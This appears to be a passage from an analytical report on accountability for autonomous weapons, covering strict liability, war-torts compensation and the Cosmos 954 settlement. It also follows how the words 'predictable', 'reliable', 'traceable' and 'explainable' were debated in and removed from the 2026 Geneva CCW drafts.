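Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. In 2022, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard developed a related idea they call a moral gambit. People accept moral responsibility for an autonomous weapon's actions, hoping it will behave as intended but knowing it may not. They consider this permissible only for non-lethal weapons, so their account doesn't close the responsibility gap for lethal ones, where it matters most.

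Accepting responsibility can create duties, but not guilt. A general who has publicly accepted it must explain a wrong engagement, apologise for it and perhaps resign, much as a minister may resign over a scandal they played no part in. If a general volunteered to go to prison for an accident nobody could have prevented, a court that agreed would be punishing an innocent person, which is the injustice that worried Sparrow. In practice, the person who signs may also have too little authority to stop the launches, and an army could then use the signature to protect everyone more senior.

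Together, the replies leave a smaller gap than Matthias and Sparrow describe. Someone can nearly always be required to explain the launch, and often someone is at fault for carelessly imposing a risk. The gap remains when people took reasonable care and had bad luck. Punishing them would be wrong, but the tanker driver's family still has to pay for a funeral.

### Liability without fault

Most legal systems have long imposed strict liability for some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. The injured person has to prove only that the activity caused the harm.

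In 2016, Crootof proposed treating autonomous weapons similarly. States would be strictly liable for "war torts", which she defined as serious violations of the law of armed conflict that give rise to state responsibility. She expected it to be nearly impossible to prove that a particular person had been careless in designing, making or using such a weapon. States are also in the best position to make the weapons safer, and have enough money to pay. A state could reduce its liability only by proving that the victim had knowingly taken an unreasonable risk.

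Strict liability also gives an army a reason to consider how often it uses a weapon. Suppose an army launches 1,000 munitions a year, 2% of them kill one civilian each, and each death costs $300,000, the amount the United States paid for each wage-earner on the Iranian airliner. If an army that took reasonable care owes nothing, it pays nothing whether it launches 1,000 munitions or 10,000. Under strict liability it pays $6 million a year, or $6,000 per launch, and a seeker with an error rate of 0.5% would save $4,500 per launch. The incentive is still weak, because these payments would add only 6% to the cost of using a $100,000 munition.

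Crootof thinks states may resist blame more than payment. The United States offered to compensate the airliner victims' families shortly after the shootdown, but rejected accusations that it had committed a crime. It also paid about $32 million to civilians harmed in Afghanistan and Iraq, or to their families, between 2001 and early 2007. A separate name for wrongs without guilt might let governments pay without admitting to a crime.

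#### Lawful harm

Under the 2016 proposal, a war tort still has to be a violation. If a reasonable mistake about a target is lawful, as some scholars hold, the family of a tanker driver killed by such a mistake despite competent testing would have no claim. The family of someone lawfully killed because he was parked beside a launcher would have no claim either.

Crootof's later *War Torts* (2022) removes this limit by proposing that states pay for acts in armed conflict that harm civilians, lawful or unlawful, whatever the weapon. As Crootof (2022) explains in *The Case for War Torts*, victims receive little under the present rules, even after unlawful attacks. A state that wins reparations isn't obliged to pass them on to the people who were hurt, and states regularly give up their nationals' claims in peace treaties. The ICC can order a convicted person to pay, but war criminals seldom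 have the money. In the case of Ahmad al-Mahdi, who attacked historic buildings in Timbuktu, a trust fund had to cover the payments, which had reached 740 people by late 2022.

Covering every weapon also avoids giving states an incentive to use more destructive ones. In the earlier example of a rocket launcher at the edge of a village, the unguided shells would hit 12 times as many houses as the learned munitions. If the state had to pay only for damage by autonomous weapons, the shells could still be cheaper.

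*Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) compares tribunals, claims commissions and victims' funds as possible institutions. *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians* (Donilon, Hathaway and Squires, 2026) builds on an American programme from the Second World War, under which Congress requires employers or the government to compensate civilian contractors for injuries from the hazards of war. It proposes that states offer similar compensation to any civilian their military operations harm. A fund of this kind would suit the tanker driver's family better than a lawsuit, because they would not have to prove how the seeker worked.

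Some writers are reluctant to separate payment from fault. Ronen warns in *Avoid or compensate* that liability without fault is likely to disrupt the balance of interests in the law of armed conflict. One can imagine a rich army treating the payments as the price of striking near civilians, or a poor one being unable to afford to defend itself in a town. Scharf and Bazzy prefer to adapt criminal law. These concerns are good reasons to keep the duty to take precautions and the criminal rules in force alongside a fund, but they are not reasons to make the family bear the cost.

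### A satellite over Canada

States have already accepted strict liability for one dangerous military and scientific technology. The *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972, copy published by JAXA) makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. If two satellites collide in space, liability depends on fault, which makes sense because both owners, unlike people on the ground, chose to take the risk. A launching state can reduce its liability by proving that the claimant acted with gross negligence or intent to cause damage, but not if the launching state's own activities broke international law.

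On 24 January 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, carrying a nuclear reactor, fell out of orbit and broke up over northern Canada. According to Canada's claim, reproduced in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), the Soviet embassy said the reactor was designed to be completely destroyed on re-entry. But debris landed in the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. All but two of the recovered fragments were radioactive, and some were lethally so.

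Canada spent almost C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed C$6,041,174.70 of it. It had to show that the debris came from Cosmos 954, but not that Soviet engineers had been careless. The origin was fairly easy to show, because one fragment had Cyrillic lettering and Soviet officials admitted where the debris came from. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of the claim and 21% of the total cost. The settlement mentions neither the convention nor liability.

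Under strict liability, much less has to be proved from technical records. The claimant needs to trace the harm to one state's object, which is close to the engineer's definition of accountability, but doesn't need to show what anybody intended. A serial number on a munition's engine might be enough.

The model would fit autonomous weapons less well in other ways. The Soviet Union had registered its satellite, but armies hide their munitions, and two armies on the same road may use the same commercial parts, so it may be hard to tell whose weapon caused the damage. The convention excludes damage to the launching state's own nationals, so a similar treaty for weapons would leave out most victims of civil wars. Only states can claim under the convention, through diplomatic channels, and a claims commission's award is binding only if both sides have agreed to be bound. Canada and the Soviet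 Union were also at peace, whereas a country at war is unlikely to pay its enemy's citizens before the fighting ends and may not pay them afterwards.

### Should the vendor pay?

Victims could also sue the company that made the seeker, but they would have trouble winning. Rethinking SLIC points out that negligence normally depends on foreseeable harm, and that a manufacturer can't foresee everything a self-learning weapon might learn. Sparrow also argues that if the maker has disclosed that the weapon may attack the wrong targets, those who send it into battle anyway take on the responsibility. A speaker on Richard's panel noted that vendors don't have to consider the law of armed conflict when they evaluate their products.

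Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the United States government and several companies that had helped to build Aegis. In Koohi v. United States (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case. American law bars claims against the government arising from combat, and the court held that the companies were protected too.

It seems better for the state to pay the victims and then recover the money from a vendor that was at fault. Similarly, under the space convention, a state that has paid can seek a share from its partners in a joint launch. The army chose the road and the time, so it should answer to the family first. It can also inspect the test data and write penalties into the contract, which a tanker driver's widow cannot do. The army should recover everything if the vendor hid results that showed the tanker problem, and nothing if the vendor disclosed them and the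 army launched anyway. Making vendors strictly liable to every victim would mostly raise the price the state pays for the weapons.

### What a payment leaves undone

Crootof accepts that money never fully compensates for a death, though it can acknowledge the loss and pay for a funeral or a survivor's prosthesis. Compensation also doesn't punish anyone. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that holding an individual responsible deters others, gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned, and helps avoid collective blame. Compensation from a state does little of this, since taxpayers bear the cost and an officer who ignored a test report may still be promoted.

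A settlement can end the search for an explanation. The Cosmos 954 agreement settled "all matters connected with" the satellite's disintegration, though many of Canada's questions about the reactor had gone unanswered for months. The tanker driver's family might receive $300,000 and never learn whether a tester had seen the seeker make the same mistake. Unless a compensation scheme also requires the army to investigate and correct the fault, the army may use the same software over the same road the next day.

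## How have governments written these words into policy and draft treaties?

No treaty yet requires armies to keep records that would explain why an autonomous weapon struck a particular target. In July 2026, the experts in Geneva were considering a draft that called on states to make autonomous weapons predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. All four words had been removed by the time the experts adopted their report in September. The United States was among the governments that objected to the words, although it had adopted "traceable" and "reliable" as principles for its own military AI in 2020.

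### Ingredients of control

The campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty article on legal review, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. In 2014 it urged diplomats at the first Geneva talks on autonomous weapons to build their discussion around the phrase. The phrase caught on, but it doesn't specify what an engineer should build or when an officer should hold fire. In a 2016 paper, the group listed what it saw as the elements of such control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the weapon, the aim and the surroundings; timely human judgement and action; and accountability.

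In its papers of 2016 to 2019, the ICRC similarly treated predictability and reliability as parts of human control, along with a person's ability to intervene, knowledge of the weapon and its surroundings, and accountability afterwards.

This history probably explains why the two sides in 2026 often failed to address each other's arguments. Defenders of the words took them to describe what a person needs in order to control a weapon, while opponents read them as separate technical standards that somebody would have to define and every weapon would have to meet. States had never settled the matter. The 11 guiding principles they agreed on in Geneva in 2019 cover human responsibility, accountability and a responsible chain of human command and control, but don't mention predictability or reliability.

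### Rules that armies set for themselves

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Its best-known sentence requires designers to build autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The sentence refers to judgment rather than control, and the directive doesn't require a person to approve each engagement. A commander can exercise judgment by choosing the place, time and munition.

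That sentence is mainly a rule for engineers, although it is about commanders. Engineers must also test the weapon in realistic conditions and minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements or let unauthorised people take control of it. Minimising failures doesn't necessarily mean keeping them below a set limit. If no available design has an error rate below 2%, an engineer who reaches 2% may have complied, even if that rate is far too high for a crowded road. Lethal autonomous weapons must pass a review by senior officials in addition to the ordinary weapons review.

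The directive is much briefer about the people who use the weapon. They must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. Deveraux (2026) identifies a gap in Pentagon policy on the use of these weapons and proposes to fill it with rules on certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Rules on authority could settle, for example, whether a lieutenant needs a colonel's approval to launch over a busy road.

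A directive is also easier to change than a statute, and Congress has responded with reporting requirements. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Secretary of Defense must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, and report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A later law requires notice of any waiver. The Pentagon can still loosen the directive, but these laws make it harder to do so quietly.

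NATO's members adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Reliability means that a system has well-defined uses and that developers test it for those uses throughout its life. Governability includes the ability to switch the system off. Engineers are mostly the ones who must meet these two principles, while lawfulness and responsibility fall largely on those who order and carry out attacks. Each member applies the principles through its own rules. Britain's main rulebook is JSP 936, on "dependable" AI, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It turns Britain's own principles, including reliability, into instructions for the teams that develop, buy and use such systems.

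These policies bind people inside the organisation that issues them. A programme manager who skips a required test may lose approval for the weapon, but another state can't bring a claim merely because the Pentagon broke its own directive. That may be why governments accept words in these policies that they resist in a treaty.

### Four words in five drafts

The Geneva group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it after each round of talks. One early version called on states to ensure that the effects of these weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for their use". The sentence was later removed, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) asked in January for its return. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14,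 No. 1* says other participants in the January consultations also noticed its removal. The words had been restored to the text by July.

| Draft | Predictable | Reliable | Traceable | Explainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier rolling text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| December 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adopted report | No | No | No | No |

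The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) listed the July paragraph among the elements that states had to keep, on the ground that it puts the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. In August, the chair suggested removing "adequately" because some delegations found it ambiguous, and he wanted the paragraph to cover the weapon's effects as well as its operation. The delegations spent most of 2 September debating the revised text.

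#### How predictable is predictable?

Türkiye's delegate objected to the removal of "adequately", saying the paragraph could now be read as demanding "a guarantee that cannot be given for any complex system", whether or not a human operates it. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye wanted the word or an equivalent restored, and said that Norway, France and Singapore had made similar proposals. Australia's delegate agreed that afternoon, saying a system should be sufficiently or adequately predictable and explainable to inform human judgement and ensure that the weapon's functioning and effects comply with the law.

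They were right about the drafting, because predictability is a matter of degree and a bare demand for predictable effects doesn't specify how much is required. Read strictly, it would rule out even howitzers. Australia's version ties the degree to a purpose. The snow-blind munition, for example, could meet that standard for a commander who knows about the problem with snow and has a good forecast. The drawback is that the user's own state would normally be the first to decide what is adequate.

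#### What do the words mean?

Russia objected that nobody had defined the terms. Its delegate said of predictability, traceability and explainability that "we still do not understand exactly what they mean", or how states would apply them in practice. He offered to work on definitions but said that mentioning the words without defining them would be a problem. The United Arab Emirates supported an appropriate level of predictability and reliability, but also thought that several of the terms had no agreed technical or legal definition.

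Britain took a more moderate line, proposing edits to the paragraph rather than its deletion. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session, its delegate said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" had no "distinct legal meaning" but were widely used technical terms. Britain proposed adding "sufficiently" before "predictable" and replacing "traceable" with a reference to explainability, which it considered closely related. The second change would have lost a distinction, because investigators may be able to reconstruct every step of a strike from a munition's log even if no engineer can explain why the seeker matched the tanker.

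A word's lack of legal meaning is a reason to define it, and treaties often define technical words. The next day a speaker from Nottingham University proposed definitions for all four words. According to the United Nations transcript, the speaker defined reliability as the "probability of correct function" of the weapon and its anticipated effects, and predictability as reliably anticipating the weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance "under foreseeable conditions of use". Traceability meant recording, retaining and reconstructing inputs, outputs and behaviour, and explainability meant understanding them.

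These definitions show that defining the terms was feasible, though they needed more work. The definition of reliability leaves out the conditions and the period. It also doesn't specify what counts as correct function, so the manufacturer of the radar-hunting munition could still quote 96% instead of 90%. The definition of predictability uses the word "foreseeable", which raises the legal question of which conditions somebody should have anticipated. An engineer can't settle that question in a laboratory, but a treaty could name who has to specify the conditions, and the test report could then list them.

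#### Is there any such rule?

The United States argued mainly from existing law. Its delegate opposed any "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system" and said, "No such norm exists under IHL." The United States proposed instead that states should test these weapons "to assess the reliability" of their functions, including how they identify, select and engage targets, so that people could understand them and use them in line with the rules on attack. Its text used "should" and "as appropriate" where the chair's draft was firmer.

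The American proposal treated reliability as something to measure in testing, but set no level that a weapon must reach. Suppose tests show that four in ten munitions will hit civilian tankers on a certain road. Under the American wording, the state has done its testing, and any limit on using the munition there must come from the rules on attack. The chair's wording would have made the poor result a problem in itself. The American approach has the advantage of allowing for the fact that the same munition may be lawful over open sea, but it makes the limit depend on a commander who may never see the test report.

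#### The case for keeping them

Pakistan's delegate gave the fullest defence of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which he called the "load-bearing connection" between human control and accountability. Another paragraph required people to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that its use would comply with the law. He argued that they need predictability to anticipate the weapon's behaviour, and that their determination is worth little without reliability, because the weapon might not behave consistently. Later paragraphs on individual accountability and investigations would need traceability and explainability, because without them nobody could establish afterwards what had happened.

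The argument is sound for predictability, at least to the degree that a particular attack requires, but slightly too strong for explainability. A prosecutor who can prove that a colonel read a warning about tankers and ordered the launch anyway doesn't need to explain the seeker's parameters.

Ukraine supported the criteria of predictability and reliability. Its delegate said that any responsible user would want a weapon to have both, so the paragraph reflected "ordinary common sense". Ukraine is at war and has reportedly used such weapons, so its support is some evidence that the criteria would not stop an army from fighting effectively. A state could still want reliable weapons without wanting other states to judge whether they are reliable enough.

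Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security jointly called predictability an "implicit operational necessity" in the law of armed conflict, since an attacker can't take precautions or assess proportionality without foreseeing the effects of an attack. They accepted that the four terms lacked settled meanings and recommended spreading their substance through the draft text instead of listing them as labels. They thought the draft already contained much of that substance.

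| Word | Where Utrecht University and its partner found the substance |
|---|---|
| Predictability | The ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate |
| Reliability | The paragraphs on stable performance, testing and bias in data |
| Explainability | The requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and effects |
| Traceability | Hardly anywhere, though it would matter most for investigations |

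To fill the last gap, they suggested a sentence saying that states should keep records, such as operational logs, that let them review how a weapon functioned. This was probably the best proposal of the day, because an engineer could build a log from that sentence and a lawyer could tell whether a state had kept one, without the two first agreeing on what "traceable" means.

### Drafting "control" and "accountability"

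The delegates also argued over older terms, including in a paragraph on training for people in the "responsible chain of command and control". The chair suggested "in control", because the people who control a weapon may not be the same as those in the chain of command. Britain preferred the standard military phrase with a separate mention of operators. Both versions are meant to ensure that both the officer who gives the orders and the person at the console receive training. The word "control" alone tends to hide the difference between these roles.

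Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted the word "human" to apply to both judgement and control. The United States had argued in 2025 that human control was a new term, that the law of armed conflict didn't require it, and that states interpreted it differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The speaker from Nottingham pointed out that by 3 September, "human" had been removed before "control" in at least two places in the draft. On its own, the phrase "control and human judgement" might allow software to exercise the control. But Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, noted that the same draft still recognised control as something humans exercise, so this reading would have been hard to defend.

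Sri Lanka worried more about the words "as feasible", which the new draft had added to the paragraph on human judgement. It thought they could turn a legal duty into an operational preference, and an army in heavy fighting might then call supervision unfeasible. The worry is reasonable, since interceptors that leave an operator four seconds to veto already make some kinds of supervision nearly useless. In Additional Protocol I, however, "feasible" limits the precautions an attacker must take and doesn't permit attacks on civilians. The effect of the new words would depend largely on whether a court applied them to the factors a person considers or to the need for judgement itself.

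Türkiye accepted that individuals can be guilty of international crimes, but considered it unsettled how this applies when a weapon identifies, selects and engages a target without human intervention. It therefore wanted the draft to say that states "should", rather than "must", ensure individual accountability. The chair replied that the draft included traceability, predictability and reliability because of this difficulty. These properties would help investigators, but even with perfect traceability, the mental element of a crime could be missing.

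### What the experts adopted

The draft of 3 September dropped "explainable" and kept the other three words. Chile recorded its concern, and Stop Killer Robots said it saw no reason for the change. The next day the chair "stopped the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline, and the delegates went into a closed evening session. The report is officially dated 4 September, although Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

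According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report removes references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development, and ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for these removals. It still considers the report a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations, because the report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and the report restricts systems that cannot comply.

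The chair summarised what remained when he presented the report to the committee preparing the November conference. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he lists the description of these weapons, a requirement of control and human judgement, and measures on responsibility and accountability. He also lists measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that the weapons' use and anticipated effects "in different circumstances can be understood". This requirement covers some of what "predictable" and "explainable" had covered, because it is hard to claim that anyone understands a munition's effects in snow if nobody can anticipate them.

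Türkiye joined the consensus but put its interpretation on record. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, it understood that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. This interpretation fits the limits before launch that the group had discussed for years. It also leaves each state much room to decide how much control is enough. Russia openly wanted this discretion. At the preparatory committee, it called human control important for compliance with the law but said that states should choose its forms and methods.

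### The November conference

The experts had recommended that the review conference endorse their set of elements and decide on future work. By then 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Austria warned that another mandate only to discuss the subject wouldn't resolve the questions three years of talks had left open. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions, and thought these weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

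The convention works by consensus, so a majority wasn't enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and rejected the word "negotiate" in the final report. On 21 November, states instead decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Its content and legal status are still undecided, and it would become a binding protocol only if a later meeting agreed to adopt it as one.

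States could produce a treaty text under a mandate to "negotiate" or to "elaborate", but a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol would have settled what kind of document they were writing. The present mandate, which uses "elaborate", lets opponents argue about that at every session. Any state can propose restoring the four words, but any other state can block the change by withholding its consent.

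### Did the deletion change any legal duty?

Removing the words from the report did not repeal anything, because they had never been law. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that its elements neither create obligations nor alter existing ones. If that is right, removing "predictable" could not have ended a legal duty, because adding it could not have created one.

Predictability and reliability still have whatever legal force the rules on attack and the duty of legal review already gave them, because those rules and that duty did not depend on the Geneva draft.

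The deletion is weak evidence that states considered such a requirement and rejected it, though a government might still cite it that way. Russia objected because it found the terms unclear, and the United States because it found no such rule in existing law. Britain was willing to keep most of the terms with changes, and many other states wanted to keep them all. Silence that results from such a disagreement doesn't show a shared belief that no duty exists. A report from 2026 also isn't part of the drafting history of Additional Protocol I, which dates from 1977.

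The argument would be stronger under a future protocol based on these elements, because courts may consult a treaty's drafting history when its words are ambiguous. Suppose such a protocol requires that people "can understand" a weapon's effects, and a claimant argues that this includes being able to explain each strike. The other side could point out that the drafters removed "explainable" from the text.

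The loss of traceability is more serious because, unlike predictability, traceability isn't already implicit in the rules on how to attack. A state can conduct a lawful strike and keep no sensor data. States have a duty to investigate suspected war crimes, but no general rule of the law of armed conflict expressly requires a munition to record sensor data. Russia wanted to delete even the paragraph on investigations as interference in states' internal affairs, and the United States wanted "should" in place of "must".

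The changes also affect who has to act, because control and human judgement are mainly demands on commanders and operators, whereas engineers do most of the work of making a weapon reliable and traceable. An earlier version, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), contained a paragraph under which states would refrain from making, buying or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully. The chair dropped it on 3 September, to the regret of several delegations. In *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, a study for a Dutch think tank, Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026) conclude that the adopted framework places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous capabilities. They recommend stronger technical standards and continuous legal review of systems that change materially.

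A less noticed edit could bring some engineers back within the text's scope. Earlier drafts described an autonomous weapon as including "functionally integrated" components, roughly those the weapon needs to work. The adopted description covers components "operating together". The chair thought the meaning was the same, but in EJIL: Talk!, Sari doubts this. A missile battery can fire without data from a military weather station, so the station isn't functionally integrated with it, but the two may operate together. If such components count as parts of the weapon, parties to Additional Protocol I might have to include them in their legal reviews, though Sari isn't sure the drafters intended this.

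A reviewer who examined those components could ask whether they keep logs, but the adopted report doesn't tell the reviewer to require logs. Whether investigators can reconstruct the strike on the tanker still depends largely on what the army wrote into its contract with the manufacturer.
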